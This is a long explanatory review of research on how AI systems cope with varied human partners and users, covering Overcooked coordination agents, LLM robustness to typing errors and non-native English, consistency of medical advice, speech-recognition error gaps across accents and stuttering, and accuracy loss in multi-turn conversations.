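Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced the game as a research test. They recorded people playing, trained a simple imitator on the recordings, and used it as a practice partner for new agents. Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with themselves, but with the imitator they scored significantly lower than agents trained for such a partner. Self-play amounts to assuming a partner who makes no mistakes and shares all of the agent's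 habits, which is even less realistic than assuming a noisy optimiser.

Tests with real people showed the same pattern, but less strongly. Training with a human model had looked more useful in tests with the imitator than it was, perhaps because some agents had learned to suit the imitator rather than people in general. The gains came mainly from agents adapting to the person's play.

Recording human games is slow and expensive, and each new task requires new recordings. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) replaced the recordings with a varied group of artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains several agents separately by self-play, so that they settle on different conventions. It also saves copies of each agent from earlier in training, which serve as less skilled partners. A new agent then learns to cook with all of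 them. When paired with people it had never met, this agent scored significantly higher than both self-play agents and agents trained with a human imitator, and the people strongly preferred it.

### Varying the partner and the kitchen

Fictitious Co-Play changes the partner but keeps the same kitchen. Jha and colleagues did the reverse with a method they called cross-environment cooperation. Their agent trained only with a copy of itself, but in constantly changing kitchens from a generator that could produce about 10<sup>17</sup> layouts. An agent that always practises in one kitchen can succeed by learning to go to the third square from the left and press a button. That habit fails when the pots and onions keep moving, so the agent has to learn something closer to cooking and delivering soup.

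Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people, 40 for each of two kitchens that the cross-environment agents had never seen. These agents scored significantly higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play agents did, even though the Fictitious Co-Play agents had trained in the test kitchens. They scored lower than agents trained with E3T, which practice in the test kitchen with a partner that sometimes acts at random. Participants nevertheless rated the cross-environment agents highest and collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agents sometimes lost points by adapting to people who were playing badly. Someone judging only by the score would miss this adaptation, and might prefer an agent that cooks efficiently but keeps colliding with people.

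Kang and colleagues' method, state blocking, produces varied partners without changing the kitchen. During training, a partner loses points for getting close to a chosen situation, such as standing in a particular part of the corridor, so it has to find another way to make soup. Changing the blocked situation produces a partner with different habits. The main agent practises with copies of itself and with these partners, without being told what the partners are avoiding. As training goes on, the method learns not to block essential steps such as picking up a plate, because the agent learns little from a partner that can't do them.

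The following table gives Kang and colleagues' results for pairs of artificial agents. The number before each slash is the average score with copies of the same agent, and the number after it is the score with agents from other runs of the same method.

| Kitchen | Plain self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-environment cooperation | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 221 / 219 | 257 / 256 |
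| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 203 / 175 | 333 / 316 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 82 / 52 | 246 / 168 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 112 / 81 | 193 / 160 |

In four kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play agents make about as much soup with strangers as with their own copies, but less than two self-play copies make together. State blocking largely avoids this loss. Kang and colleagues then had 40 people play 60-second games in these four kitchens and a fifth. State blocking achieved the highest scores in all five, with the fewest collisions per delivery. However, the researchers tuned two of its settings separately for each kitchen, and its agents had trained in the test kitchens. The result supports using the method with new people in familiar kitchens, but provides little evidence about how it would perform in unfamiliar ones.

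Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both partners and kitchens in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained a group of self-play agents across many generated kitchens, saved copies from different stages of training, then trained a new agent with these copies as partners, again across many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the kitchen's state one step later, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's next move. Performance with unfamiliar agents fell clearly when the researchers removed this prediction task.

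In one of their experiments, which closely resembles the door game, two agents on a grid have to reach the same one of two goals and stay there. With unfamiliar partners and new goal positions, cross-environment agents earned about half as much as agents trained with both kinds of variety. Changing the surroundings removes habits tied to a particular square, but a habit such as walking clockwise can survive because it works in many kitchens. In one situation in Coordination Ring, Zhang and colleagues found that some of their practice partners set off clockwise and others anticlockwise, even though all had trained across many layouts.

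In their human study, 73 people each played one 200-step game with each of six kinds of agent, in one of two kitchens. The agent trained with both kinds of variety scored significantly higher than the other five, and participants rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. But the study did not include state blocking or E3T, which had outscored cross-environment cooperation in Jha and colleagues' human study, so it is unclear which method works best with people.

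### Recognising a partner during the game

Varied training can produce an agent that tolerates many partners without distinguishing between them. In the door game, such an agent could do no better than toss a coin. If it noticed that its partner went right 70% of the time, it could go right every time and succeed in 70% of rounds.

Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that their agent tells partners apart. From its internal activity, they could estimate whether an artificial partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and the estimates improved as the game went on. In one situation, the agent could add an onion to a nearby pot that needed two more or a farther pot that needed only one. With a well-trained partner, it tended to choose the nearby pot, since it could expect the partner to bring the other onion. With a poorly trained partner, it more often chose the farther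 pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking. When the agent played with people, the same estimate of skill loosely matched how much experience they reported having with the game. The agent also predicted people's movements better than chance, but it was more accurate in games with higher scores. This suggests that it has more trouble anticipating people who play badly, who may most need an adaptable partner.

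Li, Shi and colleagues made this kind of recognition explicit in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025). Their program groups recorded games between artificial agents into types of strategy and trains a cook to work with each type. During a new game, it uses each type to predict the partner's next move and gives more weight to the types that predict well.

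In the door game, for example, suppose the program knows two types of partner, one that goes left 90% of the time and one that goes right 90% of the time, and starts with equal weight on each. After every round, it multiplies each type's weight by the probability that a partner of that type would make the observed move. If the partner goes right ten times, the second type's weight becomes 9<sup>10</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, times the first's. If the partner then switches to going left, the weights take ten more rounds to become equal again.

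The program avoids this problem by sharing out a small part of the total weight equally after every round:

new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α / K

Here K is the number of types, α is the fraction of the weight shared equally among them, and the updated weights add up to 1. With two types and α = 0.05, no type can fall below 2.5%, so the program in the example would favor the other type after two trips to the left instead of eleven. Li and colleagues tested this by swapping the partner halfway through a game. A version that didn't share the weight failed to adjust and earned less in the second half.

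The researchers also recruited 119 people to play a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits. Each person played three four-minute rounds, one with each of three kinds of agent. Teams with the agent that recognised strategies scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other two. However, the researchers acknowledge that this agent generalises only to people who behave somewhat like its training partners. It can only choose among the types it knows, so it responds to someone with a completely new way of cooking as if they were the nearest known type.

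Preparing for many kinds of partner can also make an agent worse at the task itself. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make soup without the other's help. Li and colleagues' program scored 34 to 57 points there with unfamiliar artificial partners, depending on which partners it had trained with, while a simpler agent scored 50 to 79. Many of the program's training partners were incompetent, so it completed few soups in training and had little success to learn from.

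### What the cooking games leave untested

Many of these results come from artificial partners, including imitators of people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared such imitators with the human players whose games they had learned from, counting which cook put onions in the pot and which delivered the soup. People divided the work in ways that the imitators never did. Imitators may also be trained on very little data. The one that Zhang and colleagues used for testing learned from three to five recorded games per kitchen. An agent's score with an imitator is therefore weak evidence of how it would cope with an unusual person.

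The studies with real people report averages, so an agent could have a high mean score over 73 participants and still have failed badly with three of them. Most participants were also paid, and Li and colleagues added a bonus for good performance. The games included plenty of clumsy and inexperienced play, but probably few participants put onions on every free surface as a joke or insisted on finishing one soup before starting the next.

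There is little evidence on larger groups. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) tested agents with 30 people. Ten of them each played with one agent, and the other 20 played in pairs with an agent as the third cook. Sheng and Paleja argue that no collection of artificial partners can cover everything people do, particularly as teams grow. Their method gives agents extra reward for actions that make a teammate more likely to respond usefully, such as putting an onion where the next cook can reach it. It also encourages play that resembles that of the most successful teams in training.

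With one human partner, the study's agent scored significantly more than both of its rivals in one of three kitchens. With two human partners, it did so in a different kitchen, again one of three. It showed no such advantage in the other four settings, but with ten teams in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest one. Participants trusted the agents less than they trusted their human teammates.

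An Overcooked kitchen also removes most of the physical difficulty of working together. In *Moving Out* (2026), Xuhui Kang, Sung-Wook Lee and colleagues, a separate group at the University of Virginia, built a game in which two players move furniture and other objects under simulated physics. In Overcooked, a cook can pass an onion in one step, and in only a few places. When two people carry a sofa through a doorway, each can push at any angle and with varying force, and a small difference can leave it stuck. The researchers collected more than 1,000 pairs of demonstrations from 36 people, so that others can train an agent on some people's behaviour and test it against that of the rest.

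Even the longest of these human trials lasted only minutes, so they don't show whether an agent could learn a colleague's habits over weeks, or whether the colleague would gradually adopt the agent's. The games also give the partners no way to talk, and Sheng and Paleja prohibited people from speaking during theirs. In a real kitchen, someone walking anticlockwise would probably tell their partner.

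## What happens when people write or speak in unusual ways?

The cooks in the Overcooked studies had to work in silence, whereas people can tell an LLM or a voice assistant what they want. But some people type badly, write in a language they are still learning, or stammer. Other people can usually still understand them, but a learned system may not, partly because it receives the words in a very different form.

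### How a typing error reaches the model

Before an LLM processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The LLM receives each token's number in that list, not its letters. Developers usually build the list from a large sample of text, starting with single characters and repeatedly joining the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often. A common word such as "legal" therefore gets its own token, while a rare string takes several.

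*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) gives the example of a finger that slips from G to H and turns "legal" into "lehal". A tokeniser might split this into "le" and "hal", though the pieces differ between models. A person still sees four of the five letters unchanged, but the model receives a number for each piece instead of the single number for "legal". It learned about "legal" from many sentences on courts and contracts, and now has to recover the word from two pieces that mostly occur in other contexts.

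Other errors turn one real word into another. In one of Lou and Shin's test questions, "on demand of Katrina" became "no demand fo Katrina". "No" is an ordinary token, so a model can detect that mistake only from the surrounding words.

Training on web text partly prepares models for misspellings, because the web is full of them. A model predicts how carelessly typed sentences continue more accurately if it treats "definately" like "definitely". Common misspellings appear often enough for the model to learn them, but most possible misspellings are rare or absent in the training text.

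### Typing errors in twelve languages

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a program that imitates typing errors. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops one, or swaps two typed with different hands. Judges found about 10 in 15 of its English sentences natural, compared with 5 in 15 from a simpler program that ignored the keyboard layout.

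The researchers then tested 18 models that anyone can download, from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. With one error for every ten words, the versions tuned to follow instructions lost about 4% to 10% of their average score. Scores held up fairly well on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but not on solving maths problems, perhaps because one misread word can spoil every later step.

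Larger models usually lost less of their score when the text contained errors. The smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest 3.7%, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but didn't make the models more robust. On maths problems, the tuned Gemma models' scores fell from about 48 to 33 with four errors for every ten words, and tuned models often lost at least as many points as untuned ones. Putting extra worked examples in the prompt didn't narrow the gap either.

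One comparison bears on the protection that web text gives. Zhao and colleagues gave a mid-sized Gemma model maths problems in four languages with three kinds of error, and scored its answers out of 100:

| Errors per 100 words | Ignoring the keyboard | Keyboard slips | From Wikipedia's edit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| 40 | 26.0 | 42.7 | 36.2 |
| 70 | 12.0 | 38.8 | 16.4 |

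Keyboard slips did the least harm. The researchers suggest this is because the model's training data included similar ones, but they didn't test this explanation. The last column gives some reason to doubt it, since real errors from Wikipedia did much more damage at high rates than the simulated slips. However, some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, and training on typing errors wouldn't help with those.

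At one error per ten words, the Gemma models' average score fell by 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian but didn't fall in English. The program that adds the errors leaves numbers unchanged, so these results don't cover people who type 50 for 500. They also don't cover phone keyboards.

A model that detects an error may still answer incorrectly. Lou and Shin added typing errors to 100 multiple-choice law questions and gave them to three small OpenAI models, all now superseded. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed. One model began several answers with "Likely a typo", although the instructions were to give only a choice of answer.

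### Do the effects add up?

People writing in a second language also make typing errors. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues at Harvard (2026) used software to rewrite test questions as a beginner in English might phrase them, with patterns typical of eight first languages, and then added typing errors with Zhao and colleagues' program. The following table shows how many percentage points four models lost on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and specialist knowledge. The figures for typing errors are for the highest rate, 70 per 100 words, and those for beginner's English are averages over the eight languages.

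| Model | Beginner's English | Typing errors | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3 | 4.9 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 22.7 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 | 6.6 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.7 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 27.0 |

For the first three models, the combined loss was close to the sum of the separate losses. Llama-3-8B's combined loss was much smaller than the sum, probably because a question it already gets wrong can't lower its score again. The paper's text also reports a large overlap for GPT-5.2, but its accuracy scores give the half-point difference shown above. On school maths, the combined loss was on average within about a tenth of a point of the sum.

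A developer who has measured the effects of typing errors and beginner's English separately can make a fair guess at their combined effect on questions with fixed answers, but not on open-ended tasks such as conversation. In a test of conversation over several turns, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost more from the combination than the sum of the two separate losses, while Qwen2.5-7B lost less. In a test of following instructions, severe typing errors alone cut GPT-5.2's score from 78% to 53%, and beginner's English alone cut it to 64%. Beginner's English lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score on that test by only 0.6 points.

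Few people make 70 errors in 100 words. At 10 errors per 100 words, GPT-5.2's MMLU score fell by only 0.8 points, which suggests that ordinary mistyping is a small problem for a strong model answering factual questions. The 15-point drop with beginner's English looks more serious, but rewriting a physics or law question in such simple language may remove information needed to answer it. Testing human experts on the rewritten questions would show how much of the loss comes from the models. GPT-5.2 is the newest OpenAI model in these typing studies, and the company has since replaced it.

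### The same symptoms in different words

A system can keep the same average accuracy and still treat people inconsistently. Suppose a program gives the right advice on 80 of 100 patients' messages. After someone retypes the messages in lower case, it gets 8 of those 80 wrong and 8 of the other 20 right. Its accuracy is still 80%, but 16 patients would get different advice because of how they typed. Consistency means giving the same answer to the same question put differently, and testers have to measure it separately from accuracy.

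In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested LLMs' medical advice on patient messages whose wording changed but whose clinical facts stayed the same. They took 61 questions from cancer patients, each with a case summary written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit, and altered each message in nine ways. Four LLMs answered the messages, and another program checked whether each answer recommended managing at home, visiting a clinician or having something like a lab test.

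LLMs can answer differently even when they receive the same message twice. The researchers therefore counted only the changes beyond this ordinary variation. The table gives some of their results on managing at home, in percentage points:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards staying at home | Changed that way wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
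| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Dramatic wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

The last column covers only the messages for which the researchers had reliable advice from clinicians, so its figures can be higher than those in the column before it. Typing errors changed the advice about as often as extra spaces did, but the shift towards staying at home was too small to distinguish from chance. Dramatic wording, with many words like "wow" and "really", had the largest effect in every column. The model may treat patients who sound overexcited as less ill, though the experiment doesn't establish why the advice changed.

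MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes a rise of 7 to 9 percent in recommendations to manage at home. In the paper it covers, that figure includes changes in either direction, and the average shift towards staying at home is about 5 points. Overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, so a test that reported only accuracy would have missed the problem. After the researchers added extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

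In a separate part of the study, the models had to name the disease in 1,333 cases, and accuracy did fall. Typing errors lowered it by 7.0 points when the model read a written case description and by 6.5 when it read a conversation of several turns. The average loss was almost the same for written cases (7.5 points) and conversations (7.6), although Gourabathina and colleagues describe the problem as worse in conversation. Changing the task from giving advice to making a diagnosis seems to matter more than changing the format.

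A follow-up, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), compared four LLMs with 36 medical students. The students read 800 case descriptions, including altered versions, and answered the same three questions as the models. No student saw two versions of the same case. Changes of gender and tone affected the models' answers more than the students'. But the students' recommendations changed when the case was summarized by an LLM, and the models' did not. The students also disagreed with one another more than the models did, so the models were not more erratic than people in every respect.

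The follow-up also complicates the worry about patients staying at home. Asked for a yes or no, the models almost never recommended home care, and the students recommended it about 37 percentage points more often. The earlier study had let the models reply to the patient freely. How cautious an LLM appears may therefore depend on the form of the question.

Both studies used an LLM to rewrite the tone of the messages, and it may have changed more than it was told to, although the researchers checked the rewrites by hand in the first study. All the models tested date from the time of GPT-4 and Llama 3. Newer models may be more consistent, but their higher scores on medical exams would not show that.

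### Unequal errors in speech recognition

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text, and researchers score the result by its word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the program replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in a correct transcript. If someone says "call my sister back tonight" and the program writes "call my mister tonight", it has replaced one word and left out another, so the error rate is 2/5, or 40%.

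The best-known measurement of unequal error rates is now dated. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. The systems got at least half the words wrong in 23% of the Black speakers' recordings and 1.6% of the white speakers'. Errors were more common among people who used more features of African American Vernacular English, such as saying "he a pastor" for "he's a pastor". But the gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so Koenecke and colleagues attributed it mainly to how the systems processed sounds.

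Many newer speech recognisers use an LLM to turn the sound into a transcript. Developers had reason to fear that this would make recognition worse for people who don't speak standard English, since the LLM has learned mostly from standard written English. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine recognisers of older and newer designs on recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. All nine had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which had the lowest error rate overall, got 8.5% of Black speakers' words wrong and 2.8% of white speakers'.

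The error rates are far lower than in 2020, but the relative gap is larger, since 8.5% is three times 2.8%, whereas 35% was less than twice 19%. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because sentences read aloud are much easier to transcribe than interviews. The recognisers that used an LLM did not have consistently larger gaps than the others. This is reassuring about pronunciation but shows little about grammar, because people reading prepared sentences don't say "he a pastor", so there was nothing for the LLM to "correct".

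Accents caused a different type of failure. Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, learned to predict text from 680,000 hours of transcribed speech. On Indian-accented English, its large version had a higher error rate than its small one (19.0% against 17.6%), mainly because it added words that nobody had said. One speaker's "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". Whisper replaced an improbable message with a more probable one, as GPT-4 did in the cipher experiment. All five LLM-based recognisers added far fewer words to the same recordings.

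Speech recognition systems that do well on clean recordings may do worse with background noise. On clean recordings, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the smallest differences between accents, with error rates from 4.4% to 8.0%. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate background noise, its error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell slightly for Canadian ones.

The range is wider still across Africa. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) reports average error rates as low as 12% to 18% for Kenyan and Ugandan English, but more than 25% with many systems for West and North African accents. Some varieties of speech have hardly featured in training. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites an experiment by Madden and colleagues in which the large version of Whisper got 89% of words wrong in Jamaican Patois. After further training on Patois recordings, the smaller medium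 version got 30% wrong. According to a formula Madden and colleagues fitted to their results, doubling the amount of recorded speech cuts the error rate by 17%, and doubling the size of the model cuts it by 16%. They had only about 43 hours of recordings, so there is plenty of room to add more.

### What to write down when someone stutters

*STEAMROLLER* (2026) lists five forms of stuttering that each cause different problems for speech recognisers: blocks, where the sound stops; drawn-out sounds; repeated sounds; repeated words or phrases; and fillers such as "um". Recognisers fail more often as the stutter becomes more severe, according to *What Counts as an Error?* (2026).

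These failures are hard to measure because the correct transcript depends on its purpose. *What Counts as an Error?* describes a two-second recording that one program transcribed as "and I got it" and another as "and i got i i got it". If the correct transcript is what the speaker meant, the second program added three words to a four-word sentence, an error rate of 75%. If it is what the speaker said, the first program dropped three of seven words, an error rate of 43%. The paper's review of recent work from the main speech conferences found only one study that distinguished the two standards and tested both.

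*Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and reports a survey of 70 people, including adults who stutter and speech therapists. It concludes that current speech recognisers fall short in practice and that researchers' priorities often differ from what these people need. Recent error rates are hard to find for stuttering and other conditions, such as the slurred speech that can follow a stroke. Unless researchers report which transcript they count as correct, a lower error rate could mean either that a voice assistant understands more requests or that it transcribes repetitions more accurately.

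## What happens when people leave things out, and do simulated users show it?

Typing mistakes usually leave the important facts in a request intact, but even a well-written request may omit some, because people often don't know which facts matter. According to Lou and Shin, American judges and court clerks name missing facts as a recurring problem in documents from people without a lawyer. Lawyers and doctors can find out the rest by asking questions. An LLM can ask too, but it can also assume whatever is typical and answer straight away. Lou and Shin cite research by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training LLMs to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at holding back an answer when they should.

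### The Oxford medical trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when ordinary people describe a medical problem to an LLM, using a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a terrible headache during an evening at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions each patient might have. The scenarios also included irrelevant details of the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to decide what to mention.

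Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as that of the National Health Service. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, then said what kind of help they needed and which conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group.

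The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the LLMs. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| LLM in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

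The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using an LLM. For example, if a third of the LLM users' answers named one, about 47% of the control group's answers would.

GPT-4o scored 29 percentage points lower in conversations with participants than when researchers gave it the scenario directly. Some of this drop must come from what participants typed, because the model and the medical facts were the same. Some may come from what they asked, since the researchers asked directly for relevant conditions, while a participant might only have asked what to do about the pain.

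People lost more than 31 further points between the conversation and the final answer, so they lost at least as much in reading the advice as in describing the problem. The LLMs suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants wrote down 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than someone picking from the suggestions at random. If an LLM names two conditions, one of them right, and the person copies down one at random, they will miss the right one half the time, which is close to what happened. Part of the loss also comes from the scoring, because a single match was enough and a longer list was more likely to contain one.

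The choice of what to do doesn't have that problem, because each participant picked one of five options. GPT-4o alone chose correctly in 64.7% of cases. Participants using an LLM did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

### What 30 conversations contained

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations in full, one for each combination of scenario and model. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the information needed. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the LLM asked, and in the other nine they didn't. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

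Two participants were given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain that can be fatal. They sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o recommended emergency care. It told the other participant to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present the pair as an example of inconsistency, and the symptoms were worrying enough without the sudden onset. But that participant had also left out an important fact, which GPT-4o could have obtained by asking how the headache began.

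The LLMs also made mistakes unrelated to missing facts. In two conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In two others, a model focused on a side issue, such as a passing mention of Saudi Arabia. A model gave one participant in this British study part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

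Some participants used the LLM in ways its developers might not expect. One seems to have deliberately withheld a symptom to check later whether the model's suggestions fitted it. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be due to stress, which left little room for another explanation. One participant noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone and steered it to the right answer. Thirty conversations are too few to measure how common these behaviours are. Even the true proportion of opening messages that are incomplete could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%.

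### How far the trial applies today

The trial's main limitation is the age of its models. The data date from August to October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three LLMs. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but GPT-4o already named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time, so knowledge was not the main obstacle. A newer model would help these participants mainly by asking better questions and giving advice that is easier to act on. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether gains on medical tests would carry over to real users.

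*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) provides some evidence on a later model, GPT-5, using real patients' medical questions and follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening questions and 59.0 on the next ones, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5 was still clearly better, but its lead had shrunk by about half. The follow-up questions may simply have been harder, however, and the test did not measure whether patients understood the answers.

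The trial's participants were also not ill. They read their symptoms from a page, so they could have copied out every detail, which real patients can't do. But real patients know where it hurts without remembering a text, and they have a stronger reason to persist. The scenarios covered common conditions with recognisable symptoms, and results might differ for rare ones. None of this explains why participants did worse with an LLM than with a search engine, since the control group had the same scenarios and motivation.

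### One request in several messages

Mentioning a symptom late is better than never mentioning it, but LLMs often make poor use of facts that arrive one at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split each of 600 complete requests from existing tests into pieces. In one, a school maths problem, the first piece asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later pieces add that he is fighting his sister, makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

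Another LLM, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had all the pieces and revealed at most one in each message, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation. The LLM under test could answer at any point, so it had several chances to get each task right. The conversation ended when it answered correctly or the pieces ran out. For comparison, the researchers also gave the models the original request and, separately, all the pieces as a list in a single message. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores out of 100.

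| Task | Original request | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing a database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Giving commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table in a sentence | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

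GPT-4.1's score fell by an average of 38% across the six tasks, and the average fall across the 15 LLMs in the study was 39%. Putting all the pieces in one message lowered scores by only about 5%, so the new wording explains little of the fall. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into just two pieces was enough to lower scores.

Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times with each model to separate what it can do from how reliably it does it. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on a task, roughly its best run in ten, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the requests lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, so that good and bad runs of the same task differed by about 50 points. Someone who gets a good result from trying a model once has therefore learned little about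 what the next person will get.

Lowering a setting called the temperature makes an LLM's output less random. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell to 2.8 points on complete requests but stayed around 30 on split ones. Some randomness remains even at that setting, and one different word early in a conversation can change everything after it.

### Why early guesses persist

After four messages about the snowballs, a model has been told that Jay makes 20 an hour and wants 60, so it can calculate an answer of three hours. The next message adds that two melt every 15 minutes, or eight an hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. This would be easy to calculate from scratch. But an LLM produces each reply from the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, so the answer of three hours and the reasoning behind it are now part of its input.

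Laban and colleagues found that the models often answered in full too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too much on that answer when new facts arrived. The models tended to add to an earlier attempt instead of replacing it, so their answers became longer. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. Longer replies led to worse results because they contained more assumptions that the model could later confuse with the user's requirements. This may be why o3 and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason, did no better than the others, since their replies were 33% longer on average.

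The strongest evidence that the earlier conversation lowers scores is a test of possible remedies. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when requests were split across messages. Repeating all the earlier pieces in each new message raised this to 65.3, and adding one last message that restated everything raised it to 76.6. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when the same complete list was the only message in the conversation. It had all the facts in both cases, so the 14-point difference must come from the earlier conversation. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask for a summary of everything they have said and paste it into a new conversation.

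Splitting did no such harm when the models translated a document a few sentences at a time. A new sentence doesn't change the correct translation of the previous one, whereas the detail about melting changes the whole answer to the snowball problem. Programming is more like the snowball problem, because a new requirement can affect code that already works. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), simulated programming sessions ran to eight messages and added requirements along the way. In 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, something that had worked earlier stopped working. For five of the six models, the largest losses came at the second or third message.

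### Later models

Laban's team has since tested models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%. The biggest improvement was in writing Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. The original experiments suggest that the loss comes from splitting the request, since two messages were enough to cause it, rather than from chatting "too long", as the article's title says.

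In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten LLMs in systems that search a collection of documents before answering. They used 750 factual questions that take several steps to answer, such as finding a show's creator through a character he voices. A simulated user revealed one clue at a time. They scored each answer out of 100 by how closely its words matched the correct answer. Revealing the clues gradually lowered scores by an average of 11.7% in relative terms when every search used all the user's messages so far.

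The smaller loss fits what Laban and colleagues had expected, since a short factual answer gives a model less to revise than a program or a summary. But conversation also added a new kind of failure, because the rewording sometimes made the search return the wrong documents. Even when a system found all the right documents in both versions of a question, its score was 11.6 points lower in conversation. In those cases, the LLM had every fact it needed, spread over several messages, but didn't combine them.

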